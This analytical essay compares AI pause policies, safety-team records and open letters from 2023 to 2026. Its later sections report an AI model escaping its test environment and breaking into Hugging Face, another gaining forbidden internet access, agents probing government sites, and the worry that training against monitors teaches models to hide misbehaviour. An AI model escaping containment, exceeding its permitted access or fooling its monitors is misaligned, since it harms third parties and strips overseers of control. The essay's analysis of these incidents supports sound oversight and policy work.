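With *p* = 1, as in Gan's model, crossing speed doesn't affect the hazard. With *p* = 2, crossing twice as fast doubles it. Using *p* = 2 in Gan's scenario, with the full-speed risk still at 75%, adds about 0.29 of step hazard after the pause. That outweighs the 0.201 saved, so the probability of catastrophe rises by nearly 3 percentage points instead of falling by 4.72. The pause raises the risk when *p* is above about 1.6.

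Nobody has measured *p*. It would be above 1 if, for example, people need a fixed number of weeks to notice that a new model is behaving badly, since a faster laboratory would have built the next one by then. The dispute about overhang therefore depends partly on *p*, which researchers could try to estimate by checking how often developers miss problems when they release models in quick succession.

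The 4.72-point figure also applies only to a full stop at the beginning. If safety research achieves nothing, a steady limit on research compute that causes the same one-year delay raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the laboratory spends longer at every level, including the dangerous ones.

### Growth, survival and people alive now

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025, revised January 2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast technology as a whole should advance if some of it could end civilisation. Stagnation, which earlier economists mostly treated as perfectly safe, is risky if a dangerous technology already exists. In that case, faster growth can lower risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically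 positive and may well be high.

Faster growth can raise risk at first even if it lowers the total. Suppose that the state hazard is 0.1% a year until the world reaches safety, and that the steps on the way carry a total hazard of 0.1 at any speed. If reaching safety takes 100 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.2. At double speed it takes 50 years and the total is 0.15. But at year 50 the slower world has accumulated a hazard of only 0.1. It doesn't reach 0.15 until year 75, so someone who judged the speedup before then would call it harmful.

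The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), interprets the paper to mean that slowing down usually makes things worse, but a passage it quotes from the paper is more careful. If hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth makes the transition riskier, and the safest speed may have an upper limit, though it stays above zero. This is a reason not to stop forever, but it has little bearing on a one-year pause, which would add about a tenth of a percentage point to the risk at a background hazard of 0.1% and could easily be worth it.

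How long to wait also depends on which deaths count. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares a constant background risk of extinction with a launch risk that falls exponentially. If *b* is the background risk per year and *g* is the speed of safety progress, humanity is most likely to survive both the wait and the launch if it launches when the launch risk has fallen to *b* / (*b* + *g*). With *b* at 0.1% and safety work cutting the launch risk by 10% a year, this threshold is just under 1%. A launch risk that starts at 20% takes about 29 years to fall that far. In Bostrom's basic model, with the same starting risk and safety progress, the best wait is 8.1 months, because he also counts ordinary deaths during the wait.

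Bostrom's more detailed model divides the time into phases. Before AGI exists, safety researchers make moderate progress by working on weaker systems. Once it exists but before its developers deploy it, researchers can study AGI itself. He expects very fast progress for the first weeks or months of this period, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown. For many starting levels of risk, the best plan in the model is to pause for some months or a few years after AGI is built and before it is deployed. It can even be worth hurrying through the first phase to reach that pause sooner.

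He also considers letting test results set the length of the pause. Developers would launch soon if the system kept passing safety tests and wait longer if it kept failing. This does better than any date fixed in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Bostrom's support for a late pause seems to conflict with Gan's finding that pausing near the end raises risk. They disagree about how dangerous it is to keep a very capable model without developing it further. Bostrom puts the harm from waiting at about 0.2% a month for the average person, or 0.4% in a variant where near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, the state hazard just before the end is about 0.6 a month, which gives a 45% chance of catastrophe in one month. Bostrom's picture is closer to the truth if developers can keep such a model securely contained while they study it,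 but if the model could already escape or sabotage their work, they needed to stop earlier.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to almost all of Bostrom's choices about what to count. He thinks Bostrom shouldn't have postponed considering future generations, since many living people care about them. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 20% risk of death for a chance of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper literally.

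Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving AI work into the military or coming so early that people refuse to pause again when it matters. But Häggström is right that the result depends mostly on whom one counts, as the gap between 8.1 months and 29 years shows. His objection is about standards, so evidence about a pause's effects wouldn't settle it.

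### The AI Futures Project's proposals

The AI Futures Project describes four ways for the US government to slow its leading AI companies. The first is a temporary pause, in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. The second sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. The third lets companies use only older models, say nine months old, to help with AI research. The fourth caps the risk that each company may run, for example at 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors.

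Gan adjusted versions of these rules so that each delays progress by at most a year, and compared them with the 75% risk at full speed:

| Rule | Change in risk, safety research as productive as assumed | Change in risk, safety research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute to customers | −12 points | −6 points |
| Pause, research compute to safety | −55 points | −21 points |
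| Minimum shares for customers and safety | −59 points | −15 points |
| Only older models for AI research | −7 points | +12 points |
| Limit on monthly risk | −11 points | +25 points |

The AI Futures Project thinks the limit on monthly risk would be best if the government could run it well, because it slows development most near the end, when the danger is greatest and better AI can help with safety work. In Gan's results, this late slowdown can increase total risk when safety research is weak. The laboratory then has to advance slowly with dangerous models for a long time, and a low hazard over many months can add up to more than a high hazard over a few.

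The comparison is somewhat unfair to the risk limit, because Gan's laboratory obeys it only by slowing down and moving the freed compute to safety. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to withdraw a model that misbehaves or to choose a safer design that needs more compute. Whether the limit raises or lowers risk can also depend on what Gan holds fixed. When safety research is half as productive and full speed still carries a 75% risk, the limit in its original setting raises risk by 6.6 percentage points. If the weaker research also increases the risk at full speed to 93.5%, the same limit lowers risk by 5.4 points.

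A government might want to promise limits on both monthly risk and delay. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model, before any safety work, has a state hazard 57 times the risk limit. Bringing it under that limit takes at least 17.2 months with all compute on safety, and 30 months are available if development may run a year late. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both limits. If it is at least 69% as productive, the laboratory can meet both by spending the first year entirely on safety and then repeating its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The risk would be 8% or less, but customers would get no service until month 30.

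The AI Futures Project's staff all think it would be good to slow down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, but they disagree about whether to start now. Their colleagues Larsen and Dean want companies to begin by logging how they use their compute and publishing the totals, which an independent auditor would check. They expect the year gained from their 15% limit on capabilities research to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more lasting. Anyone judging their plan should therefore check whether that lasting arrangement exists by early 2028. If it doesn't, most of the expected benefit is missing, even if the year was calm.

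### Rivals

So far the laboratory has had no competitors that keep going while it pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country six months behind the leader. The rival gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so when the leader stops, the rival slows down and takes 12 months to catch up. Gan chose the numbers to match the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year, so the agreement between the two isn't extra evidence.

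A country that slows its own companies can lower the risk from them while raising the risk to the world. In Gan's example, the limit on monthly risk and the rule about older models both have this effect. They slow the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up by building very capable systems of its own. Someone who counted only catastrophes caused by the leader's companies would wrongly conclude that these policies lower the risk to the world.

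In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that giving each competing company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but raises the risk once AGI arrives on one side of a critical market size and lowers it on the other. So a policy that is certain to slow AI down may not make its arrival safer.

If both countries pause, each gains from the lower risk but could also gain by advancing in secret. An agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. This condition gets harder to meet over time because compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster. The rival would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months by month 24. In one of Gan's examples, the agreement stops being worth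 its monitoring costs at month 18.9, when this catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If both countries also carry out safety research that the other can verify, cooperation is supportable through month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. The AI Futures Project's international proposal, Plan A, has the United States and China pausing for five years, from 2035 to 2040, which would require much better terms than any of these. Month 18.9 is not a forecast of when a real agreement would fail, because Gan assumed how much each country values the outcome, and because both countries racing remains a stable outcome even when cooperation is supportable.

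If an agreement collapsed after 18.9 months, both countries would have about nine times the compute they started with. The AI Futures Project worries that this could cause a very fast takeoff, and its Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's compute. A review after one year would find both countries complying, and could detect the danger only by looking at the growth of compute and the cost of monitoring.

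### The assumptions that decide the sign

The productivity of safety research affects how much an early pause lowers risk far more than whether it lowers risk at all. At the start of Gan's scenario, a month of pause lowers overall risk if it cuts later hazard by just 0.17%, about a fiftieth of what Gan assumes. Even if step hazard grows with the square of speed, a cut of roughly 0.7% a month is enough to offset the risk added by catching up faster afterwards. Unproductive safety research is therefore a less likely reason for an early pause to fail than a rival that keeps going, existing models that are already more dangerous than Gan supposes, or lessons from those models that don't apply to later ones.

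The effect of a late pause is much more sensitive to how fast researchers learn and how well they can contain the model they are holding, and it also depends on when the danger stops. In Gan's basic scenario, all hazard ends at *F* = 1, on the theory that a very capable AI still under control could help make its successors safe. If the danger continues after that, safety knowledge gained at the last moment keeps protecting people, so a late pause can lower risk when it otherwise wouldn't.

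## Judging safety teams inside AI companies

Most of the benefit of a pause comes from what safety researchers learn during it, and many of them work for the companies that build the models. Their teams are hard to judge because the costs start immediately, while much of the benefit may come after a team has changed its name, lost its leaders or closed.

### How a team's effects build and fade

A new safety team has to hire people and build tools before it gets results. Other teams then have to adopt its methods before any model becomes safer, and the people it trains may do their best work years later at another company. The team often gets authority over releases last, because until it has been right a few times or something has gone wrong, managers are reluctant to let it delay a product.

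A company that dissolves its safety team can take back the team's compute and its say over releases the same day. Published methods remain available to everyone, although they lose value as other people find equivalents. Internal tools last as long as somebody maintains them. Former team members keep their skills if they continue working on safety, but their knowledge of failed approaches tends to disappear quickly because few people write it down. A rule the team wrote can stay in force after the team is gone if somebody else has the job of enforcing it.

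The imaginary safety team described earlier costs 10 units a year, and its yearly benefits grow by 4 units every year. If the company dissolves it after two years, its total benefits minus costs are −12, and benefits are running at 8 units a year. If a quarter of those benefits continue at no further cost, through people and methods that have moved elsewhere, the total rises by 2 units a year and reaches zero in year 8. If half continue, it reaches zero in year 5, exactly when it would have if the team had survived. But if the surviving benefits halve every two years, more than 52% of them must initially survive for the total ever to reach zero.

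A safety team can also do harm. RLHF began as safety research and helped turn a language model into a popular product. A well-publicised team can reassure customers and politicians while managers ignore its advice. It can also attract talented people to a company racing to build more capable AI, and they may end up helping to build it if the team closes.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 with the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then scale up its work with vast amounts of compute. It also planned to search automatically for problems in models' behaviour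 and internals, and to deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods would catch them.

OpenAI already had an alignment team when it created Superalignment, and that team's members joined the new one. Much of their research would presumably have continued anyway, so Superalignment should be compared with an OpenAI that kept its earlier team. The new team added outside recruits, Sutskever's attention and a promise of compute.

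OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Citing half a dozen people familiar with the work of the team responsible, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to this. Managers set compute budgets every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for more between those decisions. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth.

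If OpenAI meant the last of these, it had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team after ten months. The team could then receive no more compute, though OpenAI could in principle have given the compute to other teams, since it had said that it expected many to contribute. The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it was a share of a fixed amount. After the 17-fold growth that Epoch AI estimates, 20% of the 2023 total would have been little more than 1% of the 2025 total, or somewhat more if "secured" included chips on order.

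Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of Kahn's sources supported this and said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence after Altman returned. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. A similar team with a better-placed leader might have done well if the boardroom dispute caused the shortage. But if the shortage came first, OpenAI probably never gave the team the priority it had announced.

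Kahn's sources spoke anonymously. Other former staff had a reason to say nothing, because OpenAI had made people who left sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticising the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing the paperwork. Silence from people who left before then is poor evidence that they were content.

Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue the same line of research, and in June Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, describes experiments in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and other researchers can still build on it. The team's influence inside OpenAI is harder to trace. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's 2025 statement of its safety approach included seeking "methods that scale", which was also Superalignment's aim, but the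 phrase is too general to show where it came from.

### Later teams and rules

OpenAI kept reorganising its safety staff. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Brundage, left the company, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. It formed the Preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, in late 2023 and kept it after disbanding Superalignment. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz liked that the team's first set of rules had one danger threshold for releasing a model and another for training it further.

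The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, but senior management makes the final decisions and can reject the recommendations. A committee of the board oversees those decisions. By 2025, then, OpenAI had some written safety requirements that didn't depend on any one team.

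### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment during a test of its hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed them one at a time. On 7 August, it concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

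OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that OpenAI's monitors detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Under the August procedures, staff were supposed to pause a run if they couldn't clear the most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a research run now stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

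The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August works in stages. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. The 2023 pledge was 20% of all the compute OpenAI had secured, so the two figures aren't comparable.

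Monitoring could also have a delayed reversal. Kokotajlo asked OpenAI what happens if it catches a model misbehaving during training and discards only that attempt. His concern was that this might train the model to fool the monitors. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's Micah Carroll said the company was trying to be careful but still had many details to work out. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions. If that doesn't work, the monitors will catch a lot of misbehaviour at first and less later as models learn to hide it, and the drop in alerts will look like success.

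OpenAI also began working towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of an activity. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model and its safeguards had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

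### What caused the pauses

The incidents largely explain when OpenAI acted, but it is easy to match a pause with the wrong incident. OpenAI later said that its September pause began five days before it disclosed its agents' unexpected behaviour on government websites, and linked the pause to the model that gained internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) had reported that the pause came hours after the disclosure, which made the disclosure look like the cause.

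Stopping risky runs after the Hugging Face break-in was also in OpenAI's interest. Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Saxe as arguing that no company wants to train models that hack their way out and expose it to lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI had little choice but still gives it some credit, because a company that pauses when it has little to lose by doing so may later pause when it has much more to lose.

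Earlier safety work explains more of what OpenAI did about Astra. The extra monitoring of 7 August followed from a finding about Astra's capability, and OpenAI had written its rule about safeguards at the Critical level more than a year before the break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach that level. The order of events fits a link between a safety team's work and a later decision, but the team is Preparedness, not Superalignment.

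Superalignment's 2023 plans resemble the new monitoring, since both involve automated searches for problems in models' behaviour and internals. OpenAI also had monitors on its riskiest runs before July 2026, so its staff were extending an existing system. But researchers at many organisations have worked on similar methods. Design documents or code that former Superalignment members wrote before July, and that were reused in the new system, would be much better evidence of a link. If managers had refused requests for wider monitoring before July, that would suggest safety staff had the right idea but too little authority.

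The case that incidents alone prompted the new measures would be stronger if every draft of the measures dated from after the break-in, or if a company with no comparable safety team reacted to a similar incident in the same way. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was moving resources towards safety, and Altman told him that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Altman's explanation fits both views, so an assessor would want to know whether safety staff had found this misalignment in tests before July or only went looking for it afterwards.

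A pause not prompted by an incident would be the best sign of a safety team's authority. The closest example is OpenAI's decision on 28 September to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that researchers had raised concerns and that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But OpenAI announced the delay during a training pause, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

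A few days later OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was examining the incident from outside. OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information and denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. The three disputed this in an open letter. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes their warning that the firings were making colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR. It hadn't done so by 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed METR among four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The effect on colleagues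 is harder to check because, if it exists, it will consist of warnings that nobody gives, perhaps for years.

The same letter credits Wang with coining "pacing" as a word for slowing AI down, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). More than a thousand AI company employees used the word in an open letter in July, and OpenAI put it in the title of its August announcement. If Wang did coin the term, a safety employee changed how people talked about slowing AI down, though not necessarily what OpenAI decided.

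### Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Perhaps its safety teams had already done the work that OpenAI was now hurrying to do, or perhaps they had less power to interrupt training. Mowshowitz reports that, according to Anthropic's risk report, the company had to rewind the training of Mythos because of a bad alignment mistake, and Anthropic also delayed that model's general release. So both companies have changed training and releases for safety reasons. An assessor comparing the influence of their safety teams would need to know who found the problems and whether those people could have insisted on the changes.

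Written policies can't settle this either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. This is a careful way to compare companies' commitments, but companies may not keep them, as happened with the clear public commitment behind Superalignment.

### Two verdicts on Superalignment

By mid-2024, the team had probably made little difference to the safety of the most capable models, compared with what would have happened if OpenAI had simply kept its earlier alignment team. The team had published some useful research, but its members might have done much of it anyway. OpenAI had also spent ten months getting credit for promised compute that it very likely wasn't providing. If the team's overall effect was small, it was about as likely to be bad as good.

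The total effect up to December 2026 is somewhat more likely to be positive than negative, perhaps 60% to 40%, because the research stayed public and Leike took the programme to another leading company. Proof that the team's work shaped OpenAI's new monitoring would raise the 60% considerably. The original goal is still far off. In November 2026, with less than eight months of the four years left, OpenAI wrote that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. The two verdicts are too close together and too uncertain to establish a delayed sign reversal.

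Dissolving the team was a separate decision, and it could have been a mistake even if the team had achieved little by then, because it ended the team's future work. A surviving team would not necessarily have prevented the break-in of July 2026, since its job was to align future superintelligence and OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of current models.

### Records to ask for

An assessor with access to a company could settle many of these questions with ordinary internal records.

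| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Headcount each quarter, and where people went when they left | Whether skills built up, and whether they survived the team |
| Compute requested, granted and used, with the total it is a share of | Whether the team had the means to do its work |
| Methods that other teams adopted, with authors and dated drafts | Whether later safeguards came from the team |
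| Training runs and releases that changed, who asked for the change and what had just happened | Whether the team had authority or the company was reacting to an incident |
| Recommendations and requests that managers rejected | Whether the team offered reassurance without influence |
| Concerns that staff raised each quarter, and what happened to those staff | Whether people still felt able to speak |

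The rejected requests are especially useful, but a short list of them could mean that managers trusted the team or that the team stopped asking for anything managers would refuse. The assessor should therefore also ask former members privately what they decided not to request.

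## Judging voluntary rules, open letters and norms

Many of the safety rules that AI companies follow are voluntary, and companies often borrow them from one another. When enough developers follow a rule, it can become a norm, a shared expectation about how a responsible developer behaves. Norms are hard to judge after two or three years because they can spread so slowly at first that they look like failures.

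### How norms spread and how they fail

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, divides a norm's life into three stages. During *emergence*, campaigners try to persuade governments that a practice is wrong. If enough governments agree, including some that matter most to the issue, a *cascade* begins, and others join largely to protect their reputation, even if nobody at home is pressing them. During *internalisation*, laws, professional training and habit make the norm so ordinary that people stop arguing about it. Finnemore and Sikkink thought a cascade rarely began before about a third of countries had joined. For example, about 60 countries supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December.

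Suppose ten companies review a proposed safety rule every six months. One adopts it unprompted, a second will adopt it once one other company has, a third once two have, and the remaining seven once three have. The number of adopters at successive reviews is then 1, 2, 3, 10. If the third company instead waits for three others, the number is 1, 2, 2, 2 and never rises. Two companies have adopted the rule by the second review in both cases, so counting adopters at that point can't show whether all ten will eventually adopt it or only two.

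A burdensome rule can also collapse if each company will follow it only while all its main rivals do, because once one company drops it, the others will too. A voluntary rule can do harm even when every company follows it, if lawmakers conclude that the companies are handling the problem and drop a stricter law. Judging the rule by its number of adopters would then make it look successful.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how reputation works among AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but worries that candidates may praise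 a practice mainly to get the job, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. He also objects that part of the example Anthropic sets is racing towards superintelligence, which rivals copy too. Amodei partly agrees, saying he thinks the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### The pause letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, dated the letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

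The institute also recorded its expectations before anyone knew the result. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, it said the pause would affect only the few developers able to train such large models, and could apply to training runs above a compute threshold. It mainly hoped that these companies would stop racing and use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. It expected government measures to take longer than six months, but hoped the letter would help build the political will for them.

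No company announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter, so the delay probably reflected OpenAI's own schedule. In September, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. Governments did more. The US Senate held hearings, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from companies, and Britain organised an international summit.

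Six months after the letter, its signatories disagreed about how well it had done. In the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought governments had finally started paying attention, while the psychologist Gary Marcus saw plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws. Axios judged in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that the organisers had failed to win a pause but might be winning a longer battle. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers had damaged their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

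Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called the letter an overwhelming success. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it respectable to discuss slowing down. Elon Musk, the letter's best-known signer, had already said in June that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to a pause, according to *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023).

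Tegmark may be reporting his private expectations accurately, but his verdict uses a different standard from the one the institute published in March. By the March standard, the letter had failed in its central hope but had partly succeeded in building political will. A judge who adopts Tegmark's standard only after the pause has failed to happen is changing the test, though the letter's effects are the same.

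On the first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, was gloomier about companies and more hopeful about governments. In *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), he wrote that developers had, if anything, sped up. But President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at the British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. He complained that even careful companies would consider a pause only once their experiments were obviously dangerous. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit that description fairly well.

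Three years after the letter, the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) pointed out that humans were still around and US unemployment was only 4.3%. This is weak evidence against the letter, because its signers had asked for time to prepare and hadn't predicted a catastrophe by 2026.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and make progress too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be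 able to slow down later (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist for AI. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signers, 267 of whom gave no name. Nearly half the signers (533) were from Anthropic, with 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

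On 3 September, the sponsors of AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois called on developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing that outsiders could verify. They added that such a framework should not replace government action (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

Amodei went further than the July letter on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, and he proposed three steps:

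1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know the essay was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but doubted that the industry should regulate itself, and noted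 that Amodei's own company was winning.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone used a much more capable model to improve later models. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself. It had also delayed a training run, which Lotz (2026) reported in the headline *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

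The length of a wait is a poor guide to how much it slows AI down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model, assuming that companies apply each waiting period to every model improvement:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
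| 60 to 90-day wait for all US developers | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay is only two or three days in the same model, because the company's research continued during the delay. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Amodei still rejects a pause like the one the institute asked for in 2023, calling it infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. In his view, studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous models, and he compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A person can therefore oppose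 the 2023 pause and support slowing down in 2026 without changing their mind.

### Whether the 2023 letter contributed

The arguments made in 2023 and 2026 are very similar. In September 2023, Aguirre said the steering wheel and brakes for AI didn't exist. In July 2026, employees said the world lacked the tools to pace AI. The institute wrote in March 2023 that companies might want to pause but feared their competitors, and the employees described the same pressure. But almost anyone who thinks about companies in a race will arrive at these ideas. Katja Grace published a long case for slowing AI down in December 2022, three months before the letter.

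Better evidence would be a dated sign that the letter changed what someone later did, and there is some for the institute's own work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the institute's 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which had more than 50,000 signers at the time, as building on the letter. But an organisation is more likely to build on its own campaign than a rival or critic is. Of the four executives, only Musk had signed the 2023 letter, and by his own account he had never expected it to work. Victoria Krakovna, a Google researcher who signed in 2026, co-founded the institute, so the letter can hardly have introduced her to its concerns.

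The employees' joint statement in July 2026 doesn't refer to the 2023 letter. Several of the signers' comments mention the recent speed of progress. Amodei's September essay links to the letter, but only to say that a pause made little sense at the time. He says he changed his position because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet.

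Several other events could explain the 2026 calls even if the letter had no effect. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the dates of the first three.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it could help explain |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals what Mythos can do | Everything from June onwards |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause, and says Claude writes over 80% of its code | The July letter |
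| 21 July | OpenAI reveals its agents' break-in | The July letter and both essays |
| Early September | A researcher, Jacob Coxon, leaves Anthropic and accuses it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives | The timing of the first essay |
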